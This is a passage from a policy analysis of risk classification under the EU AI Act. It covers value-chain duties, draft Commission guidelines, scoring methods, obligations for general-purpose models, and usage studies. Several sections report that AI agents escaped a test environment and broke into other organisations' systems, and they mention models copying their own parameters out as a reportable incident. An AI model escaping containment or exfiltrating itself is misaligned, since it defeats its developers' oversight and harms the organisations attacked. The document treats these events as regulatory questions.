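The main objection to the industry's view is that a firm with twelve employees that becomes a provider has to produce evidence about accuracy, bias and robustness for a system whose inner workings it has never seen. According to Schnurr, several observers have concluded that providers in complex supply chains cannot fully comply on their own.

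BSA replies that the original provider may be unable to effectively control or see what customers do, so the business that chooses a high-risk use must be responsible for it. Neither BSA nor ACT explains in its filing how that business would get access for testing. The industry could still argue that inspection is often unnecessary. An employer can run past applications through the chatbot, change the names or the order of the CVs, and see whether the ranking changes. A firm that cannot do this can keep ranking applicants by hand.

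That reply works quite well for the employer with 20,000 applications. But a firm that hires four people a year has too few CVs to detect any but the most obvious bias, and it may not notice when an update changes the results. The amended Act lets small and medium-sized companies simplify their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size, which reduces the paperwork but does not provide the missing test data.

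The chatbot company could run many of these tests once for all its customers, and each employer could then check the ranking against its own vacancies. Article 25(2) supports this division of work when it requires the original provider to cooperate. The provider doesn't have to cooperate when an exclusion applies, and that is also when the employer is most likely to be using a product that nobody has tested for hiring.

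### The guidelines on Article 25

The European Union's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidance on these rules, and the draft on high-risk classification leaves the details to that guidance. Paragraph 14 of the draft only restates the three cases in Article 25(1). MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the AI Office would develop guidance on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026.

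The Commission does not appear to have published this guidance as of early December 2026. Its programme of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists the rules on substantial modification as a separate document. A company that both adapts a hiring tool and gives it a new purpose may therefore need to consult two sets of guidelines, neither of which seems to exist yet.

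## The view that the effect on people should decide

Rights groups and some legal scholars think a system's risk should be judged by its effect on people. They doubt that a provider's description or a list of uses can settle how risky it is. If a woman loses her housing benefit because of a chatbot's mistake, it makes no difference to her whether the provider's manual excluded that use or the benefits office chose it. The rights groups mostly want the Commission to read the Act's lists more broadly and its exceptions more strictly, while the scholars want someone to assess the risk of each deployment.

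### Systems that shape a decision without making it

The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital-rights organisation, responded to the Commission's draft guidelines in 2026. Its main demand was that a system that materially influences decisions should stay high-risk even if it appears to meet one of the exceptions in Article 6(3), according to *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE.

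The European Commission comes close to this position, since its draft also ties the exceptions to a lack of material influence. But paragraph 88 rules out any separate assessment of risk, so a provider whose system fits the wording of an exception doesn't have to show that decisions would have been the same without the system.

In the draft's examples on public benefits, the European Commission classifies a chatbot as high-risk when it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits, because the answers shape the decision. Another chatbot answers factual questions about an application for healthcare benefits, such as the applicant's age. The Commission accepts that the decision depends on these answers too, but exempts the chatbot because it only supplies existing facts and the caseworker must review them. For similar reasons, the Commission exempts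 a tool that summarises medical reports.

A factual error can cause a claim to fail, just as wrong legal advice can. If the chatbot misreads a date of birth, the applicant may miss an age limit. If a summary omits a second diagnosis, the caseworker can't see the omission on the screen. Both exemptions therefore rely on the caseworker opening the original documents. According to CADE, CDT Europe complains that some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category, and these two examples fit that description. The draft itself supports this complaint, since the Commission says elsewhere in it that a human reviewer does not change a system's purpose.

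CDT Europe also wants the guidelines to put more weight on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. A caseworker who is formally responsible for every decision may still accept a wrong answer or fail to look for something the tool didn't mention. Even a careful caseworker with forty files to close by Friday has a good reason to stop opening the reports if the summaries have been accurate for three months, and that reason gets stronger as the tool gets better.

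*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, explains that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness alone won't give the caseworker more time. The duty also does not cover exempt systems. The medical summariser is exempt partly because a caseworker reviews the reports, but its provider has no duty under Article 14 to warn her against skipping them.

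The Commission can reply that a caseworker who reads the reports loses little by also having a summary, and that full high-risk duties for every summariser would discourage useful tools. That is a fair point, but it depends on whether caseworkers do read the reports. A benefits office could check by logging how often staff open the originals, or by putting faulty summaries into training files and counting how many the staff catch. An exemption that relies on human review should require such evidence.

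### Effects that the lists leave out

CDT Europe's second complaint is that the Commission reads parts of Annex III too narrowly. The Commission excludes tax remission from "essential public assistance benefits" because it is not a benefit or service as such, even if it supports people financially. CDT Europe wants tax credits covered where they affect access to social support. A family that loses €200 a month is equally worse off whether the money came from tax credits or child benefit. CADE reports that CDT Europe also wants the Commission to treat AI that assesses pupils during a course the same way as AI that grades them at the end, since both can affect how much they learn.

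The tier can also depend on who runs the system. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf. The European Commission explains that a private body acting on its own initiative does not act on an authority's behalf. So if a charity decides on its own to run a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for housing benefit, the chatbot seems to fall outside point 5(a). People who believe a wrong answer lose the same money whether it came from the charity's chatbot or from the council.

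For elections, the European Partnership for Democracy objects to the emphasis on what a system is meant to do. The Commission excludes general recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, although it accepts that they can influence political opinions in practice. The Partnership wants the guidelines to cover recommenders tuned to amplify or suppress electoral content. It also wants the status of voter-data analysis to depend on whether the results feed into messages to voters. But it does not judge every system by its effects. It would leave out AI that checks lists of eligible voters, because that work is administrative. It concedes that errors could affect participation, and a voter wrongly removed from the register may be unable to vote.

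Consumer groups made a similar case while the Act was under negotiation. Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted those who deploy generative AI to monitor and address its effects on consumers throughout the system's life. For the rules that apply before sale, BEUC wanted lawmakers to return to the original high-risk classification, which had no exceptions for listed uses.

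CDT Europe and AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's wholesale financial markets, disagree about whether the Act should cover simple statistical models such as logistic regression. A logistic regression can estimate how likely a borrower is to default from a weighted sum of factors such as income and past debts. AFME argues that static models of this type should not count as AI systems, because they are deterministic, do not adapt and are easy to explain. CDT Europe opposes excluding them because they can still affect fundamental rights in credit scoring, insurance and welfare. A rejected borrower goes without the loan whether the model is simple or complex, and a weighted sum can discriminate by postcode. AFME's point about explanation does matter for an audit, since an outsider can read every weight. But the size of a model's effect can't settle whether the Act covers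 it, because the Act applies only to AI systems, however much harm other software does.

### The four components of risk

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) criticise the Act for determining a system's risk mainly by its broad area of application. They propose a more radical change, under which the same system could pose unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk, depending on the situation in which people use it.

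They take their method from research on climate change, and a flood is the easiest way to understand it. A river in flood does little damage if nobody lives beside it, if the houses stand on stilts, or if a barrier holds the water back. Novelli and colleagues break the risk of an AI system down in the same way:

- Hazard is the source of possible harm, such as poor training data, an opaque model or mistakes in supervision.
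- Exposure covers the people, goods and rights within reach of the hazard.
- Vulnerability covers whatever makes those people more likely to suffer, such as poverty, ill health or little education.
- Response covers the measures that already reduce the risk, such as data protection law, quality rules for data and human oversight.

An assessor also has to consider how these factors combine. Some add up, while others make each other worse. For example, a benefits chatbot that handles Arabic badly does more harm in a district where many claimants speak little else. Factors can also set off a chain of harms, as when a lost benefit leads to unpaid rent and then eviction. The assessor should also count the harm that regulation itself may cause, such as when a city withdraws a useful advice service because it can't afford the paperwork.

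Novelli and colleagues use this description to assign a tier. Hazard and response determine how likely the harm is, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it would be. A grid then gives the tier for each combination of likelihood and severity. Serious harm counts as minimal risk if its likelihood is below 20%, high risk from 20% to 60%, and unacceptable risk above that. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that others might draw the boundaries differently.

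Finally, they test whether the tier is proportionate, with a formula adapted from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

result = (I × W₁) / (C × W₂)

Here I is how much the tier's duties interfere with the value the system serves, such as quick access to advice. C is how important it is, in this situation, to protect a competing value, such as a correct decision about someone's benefits. W₁ and W₂ are the general importance of the two values. Novelli and colleagues set I at 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for a ban, and use the same numbers for C. They suggest that a tier fits if the result lies between 1 and 4. A result below 1 means the duties are too weak for what is at stake, while one above 4 means they interfere with the first value far more than they protect the second.

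### One chatbot for 200 caseworkers or 200,000 claimants

Suppose a city builds a benefits-advice chatbot on a general-purpose model. In one version, 200 trained caseworkers each ask it about 100 individual claims a year, so its answers affect 20,000 people. In the other, 200,000 claimants use it directly for general advice about what they could apply for.

The scores below are invented and run from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), so a high score for response means weak safeguards. Novelli and colleagues do not prescribe a formula for adding up the four components, and the weighted average here is a simplification.

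| Component | Caseworkers' version | Claimants' version | Reason for the invented scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 5 | 2 | Advice on a specific case goes into a binding decision; general advice does not |
| Exposure | 3 | 4 | Tens of thousands of people affected, against hundreds of thousands |
| Vulnerability | 4 | 4 | The people affected depend on benefits in both versions |
| Response | 2 | 5 | Trained staff can check answers and claimants can appeal; nobody checks what a claimant reads alone |
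| Average with equal weights | 3.5 | 3.75 | |
| Average with hazard at 40% and the others at 20% each | 3.8 | 3.4 | |

With equal weights, the claimants' version is riskier. If an assessor who cares most about errors in binding decisions gives hazard 40% of the weight, the caseworkers' version is riskier. Both weightings are defensible, and the facts about the chatbot are the same under each.

The score also depends on which people the assessor counts. If she counted the 200 users instead of the 20,000 people whose claims they decide, the exposure score for the caseworkers' version would fall to 1 and its equally weighted average to 3.0. Counting the users would be a mistake, because the caseworkers don't lose money when the chatbot is wrong.

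The harm in the claimants' version is harder to see. A man who reads that he doesn't qualify may never apply, so he has no decision to appeal and an auditor has no file to review. If the city told everyone how to reach a caseworker and to apply if in doubt, the response score might fall from 5 to 3 and the equally weighted average to 3.25. The scores are more useful for finding easy changes like this than for ranking.

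The proportionality formula is just as sensitive. If quick access to advice and correct decisions have the same general importance, W₁ and W₂ cancel out. When protecting claimants from wrong advice is rated 4, limited-risk duties give 2/4 = 0.5, high-risk duties give 4/4 = 1, and a ban gives 16/4 = 4. Both the high-risk tier and the ban fall within the accepted range. Another part of the test favours the measure that interferes less, so the high-risk tier would be preferred if it protected claimants about as well as a ban. But if the assessor rates the same protection 2, the results double, so limited-risk duties become acceptable and the ban is no longer acceptable.

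Novelli and colleagues' worked example has the same weakness. They assess a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the result is exactly 4, at the edge of the range. They note that a lower value for the competing principle could put the result outside the range.

Under the Act, the tier would depend on the intended use, not on the scores or the number of users. The caseworkers' version is high-risk under the Commission's draft because its answers concern individual claims. The claimants' version would also be high-risk if the city intended it to assess whether a particular person qualifies, but probably not if it only gave general information.

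### Who assesses the risk, and how they count it

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the Act already combines abstract and concrete risk assessment. The legislator assessed risk in the abstract when it assigned kinds of use to tiers, and the Commission does the same when it amends Annex III. Providers and deployers assess the concrete risk of a particular system, for example to claim an exception or to manage the risks of a high-risk product. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but Gasiola and colleagues find no official method for calculating it.

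Gasiola and colleagues warn that this gap invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks the interpretation that makes its system look safest. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the claimants' chatbot causes someone to lose a benefit. The provider can truthfully report a 0.01% chance of harm per answer. But if 200,000 claimants each ask five questions in a year, the chatbot gives a million answers, and about 100 people lose a benefit. A provider may also collect too little data to observe any harm, then report a probability of zero. As a remedy, Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimates under several definitions of probability.

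Another problem with multiplying probability by severity is that a very rare catastrophe can get the same score as a minor nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first. The Act bans the police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, with certain exceptions, regardless of how often this does harm. An assessor taking the same approach to the benefits chatbot would ask how bad it is to lose a month's rent before asking how often it happens.

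Gasiola and colleagues think that providers and deployers can reclassify a listed system if it poses no significant risk in its actual use, and that the four exceptions only indicate when this is so. The Commission holds that only the four exceptions count. On that reading, a provider gains nothing by quoting a low probability of harm, but it could still manipulate the classification by describing the chatbot's task as narrower than it is.

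Under the Commission's reading, deployers also cannot use the scenario-based method to contest a high-risk label by showing that the risk is not significant. Novelli and colleagues proposed this use and two others before the Act was final. They called the second, in which lawmakers would rebuild the tiers around scenarios, the least practicable of the three. The third, using the method for the risk management that Article 9 requires, is still possible.

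### Rights that an average can hide

A chatbot might give quick, correct advice to 190,000 claimants and wrongly tell the other 10,000, most of them disabled, that they do not qualify. Its average score could still look good. Critics of scoring object that a right protects each person, so better service for the majority cannot make up for discrimination against the rest.

Those who want to measure risk concede part of this. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission found in its 2021 impact assessment for the Act that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can assign binding numbers to the EU's rights in advance and that attempts to rank those rights strictly have failed.

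They reply that courts still weigh rights against each other all the time. A judge who decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business has ranked the two in that case without giving either a numerical value. An assessor can likewise judge one interference worse than another without claiming it is exactly twice as bad. Gasiola and colleagues add that if a system affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. For the benefits chatbot, the city could treat discrimination against disabled claimants as a fault it must correct, whatever the average.

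Two researchers who worked on the scoring method have since helped to develop an alternative based on legal argument. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) start with a broad scenario, such as AI in public benefits, and divide it into narrower ones, such as advice on disability benefits. For each, they identify the legal duties and rights involved and settle conflicts by asking whether the interference with a right is proportionate. New facts can overturn their conclusions. For example, the city might conclude that its chatbot may advise all claimants, then drop that conclusion when tests show that the chatbot misleads disabled people.

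Written reasons are easier to dispute than a score of 3.5, but they make it harder to compare hundreds of deployments. A company can also slant written reasons in its own favor as easily as it can slant the weights used to calculate a score.

A case-by-case approach is most dangerous when applied to the bans. Novelli and colleagues suggest that deployers should be able to contest the "unacceptable" label as well as the high-risk one. An employer could then argue that its system for reading staff's emotions does little harm in its office. Liberties (2025), a civil-liberties organisation, pressed for the opposite in an earlier consultation, asking the Commission to affirm that high-risk classification does not undermine the bans on emotion recognition and other biometric practices. Liberties has the better case, because a ban that each employer could argue its way out of would protect few employees,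 who cannot check the employer's assessment.

### Knowing the tier before the sale

Businesses object that they need to know a product's tier before they build and sell it. When the consultation on the draft guidelines closed in July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups had complained that the text leaves legal uncertainty and could put too many systems in the high-risk category. For example, the Commission's draft extends the entry on life and health insurance to personal pension products, which Annex III does not mention. PensionsEurope (2026), an association for the pensions sector, says this creates uncertainty for providers and deployers.

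A tier that depended on each deployment would be far less certain. The city's chatbot might begin as a pilot with 500 claimants and have 200,000 by winter. If that growth moved the chatbot into the high-risk tier, its provider would need a conformity assessment it should have completed before launch. A company that sold the same chatbot to 300 councils might have to track 300 classifications.

Industry could also benefit from assessing actual risk, because this could free harmless uses from high-risk duties. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) starts from the Act's claim that its risk-based approach avoids over-regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported the paper, though Ebers describes it as independent academic research. CDT Europe wants more attention to effects to keep systems in the high-risk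 tier, but evidence about effects could also take other systems out of it.

Novelli and colleagues admit that their method could deter investment in the short run. To reduce uncertainty, they would have the Commission set the main risk factors and their general weights in advance for each area in Annex III, and have national authorities assess particular cases. Fixed weights would make manipulation harder, but a product's tier could still change as its users change, and the authorities would have an enormous number of cases to assess.

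A more workable answer is to keep the published list for setting the risk tier and use the concrete assessment only to decide how thoroughly to check the system. The Act offers some basis for this, since Gasiola and colleagues point out that its requirements for high-risk systems already scale with the intended purpose and the concrete risks. A provider would know its duties before the sale, and a badly chosen weight would lead to too little testing instead of no duties. Companies would still have a reason to understate their scores, since thorough tests cost money. An authority could limit this by fixing the weights before companies fill in the scores, and by requiring some checks, such as those for discrimination, whatever the total score.

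This division does not help people who use a system outside the high-risk tier. The Act would not require any test of the advice given by the charity's benefits chatbot, even if the chatbot scored 5 on every component. The Commission could change that by adding the use to Annex III, provided it found the risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

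## The view that the model's capability should decide

Some dangers come from the model itself, whatever product uses it. Suppose the model behind the eight invented products can find security flaws in other companies' software and write programs that exploit them. The teams that build the email tool and the CV formatter have no reason to test for this ability, and no risk tier requires them to. But a user who can get the email tool to pass instructions to the model might use it to attack a hospital's network.

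Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, set out the case for checking models separately from the systems built on them. A model gets its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and examining one application can't reveal them all. For example, whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, which its developer controls. The developer can fix such a fault once, whereas each product team would need its own filter, and some might not add one.

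Events in the summer of 2026 support this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. No customer had chosen a use for those agents, so neither a product description nor a list of uses would have prompted anyone to check them.

A product's design still matters because it determines how much of the model's ability a user can reach. A hacker can do far more with an agent that has web access than with a CV formatter that can only fill in fixed columns.

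### How the Act sorts models

The first question under Chapter V is whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

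Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. None of these basic duties requires a safety test.

The Act makes testing compulsory for models with systemic risk. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official text as amended, sets out two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a hundred times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The second is for the Commission to designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

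Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they can estimate the total before the main training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the computing threshold, which may be before there is a finished model to test.

A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove the label, so a model that could help with a cyberattack keeps it even if its filters block every request for such help. Under the ban on intimate imagery, by contrast, good filters can take an image generator out of the banned category.

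When deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reprints. These include the model's size, data, training compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of registered end users, as well as whether its reach gives it a high impact on the market. The Act presumes a high market impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This presumption applies to only one criterion, so a popular model is not automatically classified as having systemic risk.

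Exposure therefore matters here too, but Annex XIII measures it by the number of users, not the number of people their decisions affect. If 10,000 employers use a model to rank job applicants, the business-user figure is 10,000, regardless of how many applicants they reject.

A start-up that fine-tunes a licensed model on CVs will rarely become the model's provider. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

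### What developers of systemic-risk models must do

Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and attack.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. A developer that does not sign the code must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

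Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes, applies and updates a framework that explains how it keeps systemic risks acceptable. The risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The signatory has to estimate how likely and how severe each is.

Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires independent external evaluators unless the developer shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The Act is less strict, because recital 114 accepts internal or external testing. But a signatory to the Code must normally let outsiders test its model, while the provider of a CV-ranking tool may assess its own product. An auditor who reads that a model complies with the Code should ask whether outsiders tested it or the developer used an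 exception.

Commitment 8 concerns who inside the company is responsible for risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published on 28 October, developers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor could ask, for instance, whether the person who provides assurance can see failed tests without asking the team that wants to release the model.

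Commitment 9 covers incident reports. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems. It also counts malfunctions that lead to harms the Act lists for AI systems, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights.

### Why a tested model gives a product no tier

Suppose the invented model passes all these checks. Its evaluators have tried to get its help with weapons and cyberattacks, but nobody has asked it to rank 500 applicants for a nursing job, so the recruitment firm still has to test how it does that. The ranking tool is high-risk however well the model performed, because the criteria in Article 6 do not include the model's class or test results.

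| Product | Built on a model with systemic risk | Built on a general-purpose model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Email tool | Lowest tier; the model's developer has the basic duties and those of Article 55 | Lowest tier; the developer has only the basic duties |
| CV-ranking tool | High-risk; the developer has the basic duties and those of Article 55 | High-risk; the developer has only the basic duties |

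An email tool stays in the lowest tier even if its model could help someone attack a hospital. Moving the tool into the high-risk tier would do little about that danger, because its provider would have to document how the tool drafts emails and would probably lack the skill to test for cyberattacks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* makes clear that the model developer's duties apply whether it offers the model alone or inside a product.

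### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute. A fixed compute threshold can then miss dangerous models while still covering older models that newer ones have overtaken.

The rules also leave a gap for synthetic data, which is training material generated by another model. If the data are not public, a developer must count the operations used to generate them but, according to the European Commission, not those used to train the model that generated them. A small model can therefore learn from a much larger one and stay below 10²⁵ operations.

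Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ operations in the amended text of 27 July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and had given the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. California's threshold for frontier models is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, so regulators disagree about the level of compute at which models become dangerous.

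Supporters can reply that training compute is used only to choose which models to examine first. Developers can calculate it before training, but they cannot run a benchmark until they have a model to test. It also gives companies early certainty about a model's tier, which they would not have if the tier depended on each deployment. The Commission can correct mistakes by accepting a provider's objection or by designating a smaller model.

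This argument defends the threshold well for large models. It is weaker for small ones, because a developer whose model is below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, which must find out some other way that the model is dangerous.

### ESM3, a specialised model outside the rules

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A scientist enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine whether Chapter V of the Act applies to ESM3. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

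They acknowledge that their risk ratings are subjective, and they cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to increase real-world risk. The legal gap exists whichever side is right, because unless Article 55 applies, the developer has no duty under the Act to find out whether the tools increase that risk.

The Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose, and ESM3 may not qualify, mainly because it generates proteins, not text or speech. The Commission's guidelines treat language as the usual sign of generality, and they also exclude models that can only simulate physical systems. Annex XIII does mention "biological sequences" as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers had biological dangers in mind.

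Compute may be a second obstacle for the smallest version, which anyone can download. Qureshi and colleagues put its training at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the 10²³ line. That seems too high. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data:

6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

The developer would have had to run the model through the data about 165 times to reach the published figure. The figure is probably for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through an online service with safety filters. If so, the downloadable version fails both parts of the Commission's test.

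Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies. They think the easiest short-term solution is for the Commission to interpret "generality" more broadly and designate ESM3, preferably while also revising its guidelines. Lawmakers could amend Article 51 so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, although these would not stop misuse inside the Union.

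The first remedy looks feasible, because the guidelines already allow exceptions for models that fail the usual test but can do a wide range of tasks. The difficult question is whether designing, comparing and annotating proteins counts as a wide range. ESM3 is a poor argument for going back to classification by use, because Annex III, the high-risk list, has no entry for protein design. A stricter reading of that list would not cover the model either.

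### Why most other countries regulate use

The EU is unusual in placing these duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. They found no law outside the EU that requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions concern what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Only 22% of all the provisions they recorded are in binding law.

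Governments in the survey mostly extended existing powers, which mainly concern use, and this probably explains the results better than a belief that models need no rules. Four in five of the bodies involved had their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue, and they already supervised banks, platforms or public purchasers. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading models come from, and so misses California's law, which puts duties on frontier developers.

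The more serious objection is political. Schwab and colleagues discuss the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is fragile and that countries without such developers should focus on how people deploy models. Some evidence supports this view. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, after months of requests from Brussels. It also reported that Donald Trump threatened tariffs after Brussels fined Google under another law.

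But regulating deployment also has limits for a country that only imports models. The country can punish a company that misuses a model, but it cannot see the training data or run the developer's tests. If the EU obtains a safer model, other countries may benefit, because developers often sell the same model everywhere.

### The AI Office begins to use its powers

The duties for model developers have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer also risks a fine for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

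The 60-member scientific panel supports the Office in this work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a confidential channel that companies building on a model can use to report its developer. The recruitment firm could use it if the developer failed to provide the required documentation.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported the first known use of the new powers in September, when the Commission asked several developers for information without naming them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the enforcement to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office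 found the documents insufficient. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

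### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research and development. IAPP explains that the Act does not apply to this work before a model reaches the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. MLex (2026) says that the exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes a supposedly closed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

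The Commission's position has support in its guidelines, under which a model's life begins with the main training run and the developer must assess systemic risk from then on. Recital 114 also calls for evaluation, particularly before the first sale. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Much may depend on which model each agent was using. The Commission treats every version that a developer derives from the same training run as one model. If an agent ran on a version of a model already on sale, its developer could hardly claim that the model had not reached the market. (The same rule can also help developers. If the original model was on sale before 2 August 2025, a new version may have until August 2027 to comply.)

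A new, unreleased model would give the developer a better defence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers. A test does not obviously qualify. The Commission could still argue that a developer breaks the law if it tests a model carelessly and then sells it. That argument fails if the developer never releases the model, even though an escaped agent can do the same damage. In September, MLex reported that lawmakers and legal experts were already debating whether to update the Act to cover models in testing.

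## Do stated purposes match what people do with a model?

Each of the four views assumes something about how people use general-purpose assistants. The Commission's approach works only if a provider's documents roughly describe that use, and the industry's approach works only if businesses know which high-risk uses they have chosen. Published studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, which draw on millions of messages, show that people use the assistants for a very wide range of work, but not how often they use them to judge a job applicant, a borrower or a pupil.

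### What the usage studies count

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that an employer buys and administers for its staff. They took 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, six months after each had adopted the product, and used an automated classifier to sort them into 60 kinds of task. More than half of active users did documentation or technical writing in a given week. Large shares also used the chatbot for research, planning, legal work, data analysis and finance. (OpenAI employs three of the five authors and paid the other two as contractors.)

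This breadth supports the Commission's presumption about chatbots sold for any task, since customers use them for many. But none of the 60 categories covers judging a candidate or an employee. The two that mention careers are for advice and for help with a job search, so they mainly cover what jobseekers do. If a recruiter pastes in 40 CVs and asks for the best five, the classifier might file her message under data analysis or information about people. The job titles OpenAI recorded include recruiters and HR managers, but they don't show what those users did with CVs.

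Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its assistant, Claude, by what Claude produced. In its June report, explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Anthropic also labelled each conversation as work, personal or coursework, and the same type of output often served different purposes. For example, 44% of the conversations that produced a plan or strategy were for work and 49% were personal. Anthropic warns that the type of output does not show its purpose. A report could describe last month's sales or explain why an employee should be dismissed.

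In education, too, usage categories may not show whether a use is high-risk. Roughly one ChatGPT message in ten involves tutoring, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Annex III covers admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A pupil who asks why the French Revolution began is doing none of these, but a lecturer who has the chatbot mark 30 exam essays probably is. OpenAI's list of 60 tasks has a category for reviewing and developing academic essays, which could cover both the lecturer's request and a student's request for help improving her draft.

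### Small shares, large numbers

OpenAI's guide to its public usage data has a more detailed list that comes closer to the Act's categories. It contains 332 work activities from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. The activities include recruiting or hiring, evaluating personnel, and assessing students. Each month, OpenAI samples 100,000 messages from individual accounts, and its classifier assigns at most one activity to each message. OpenAI publishes the results for the United States.

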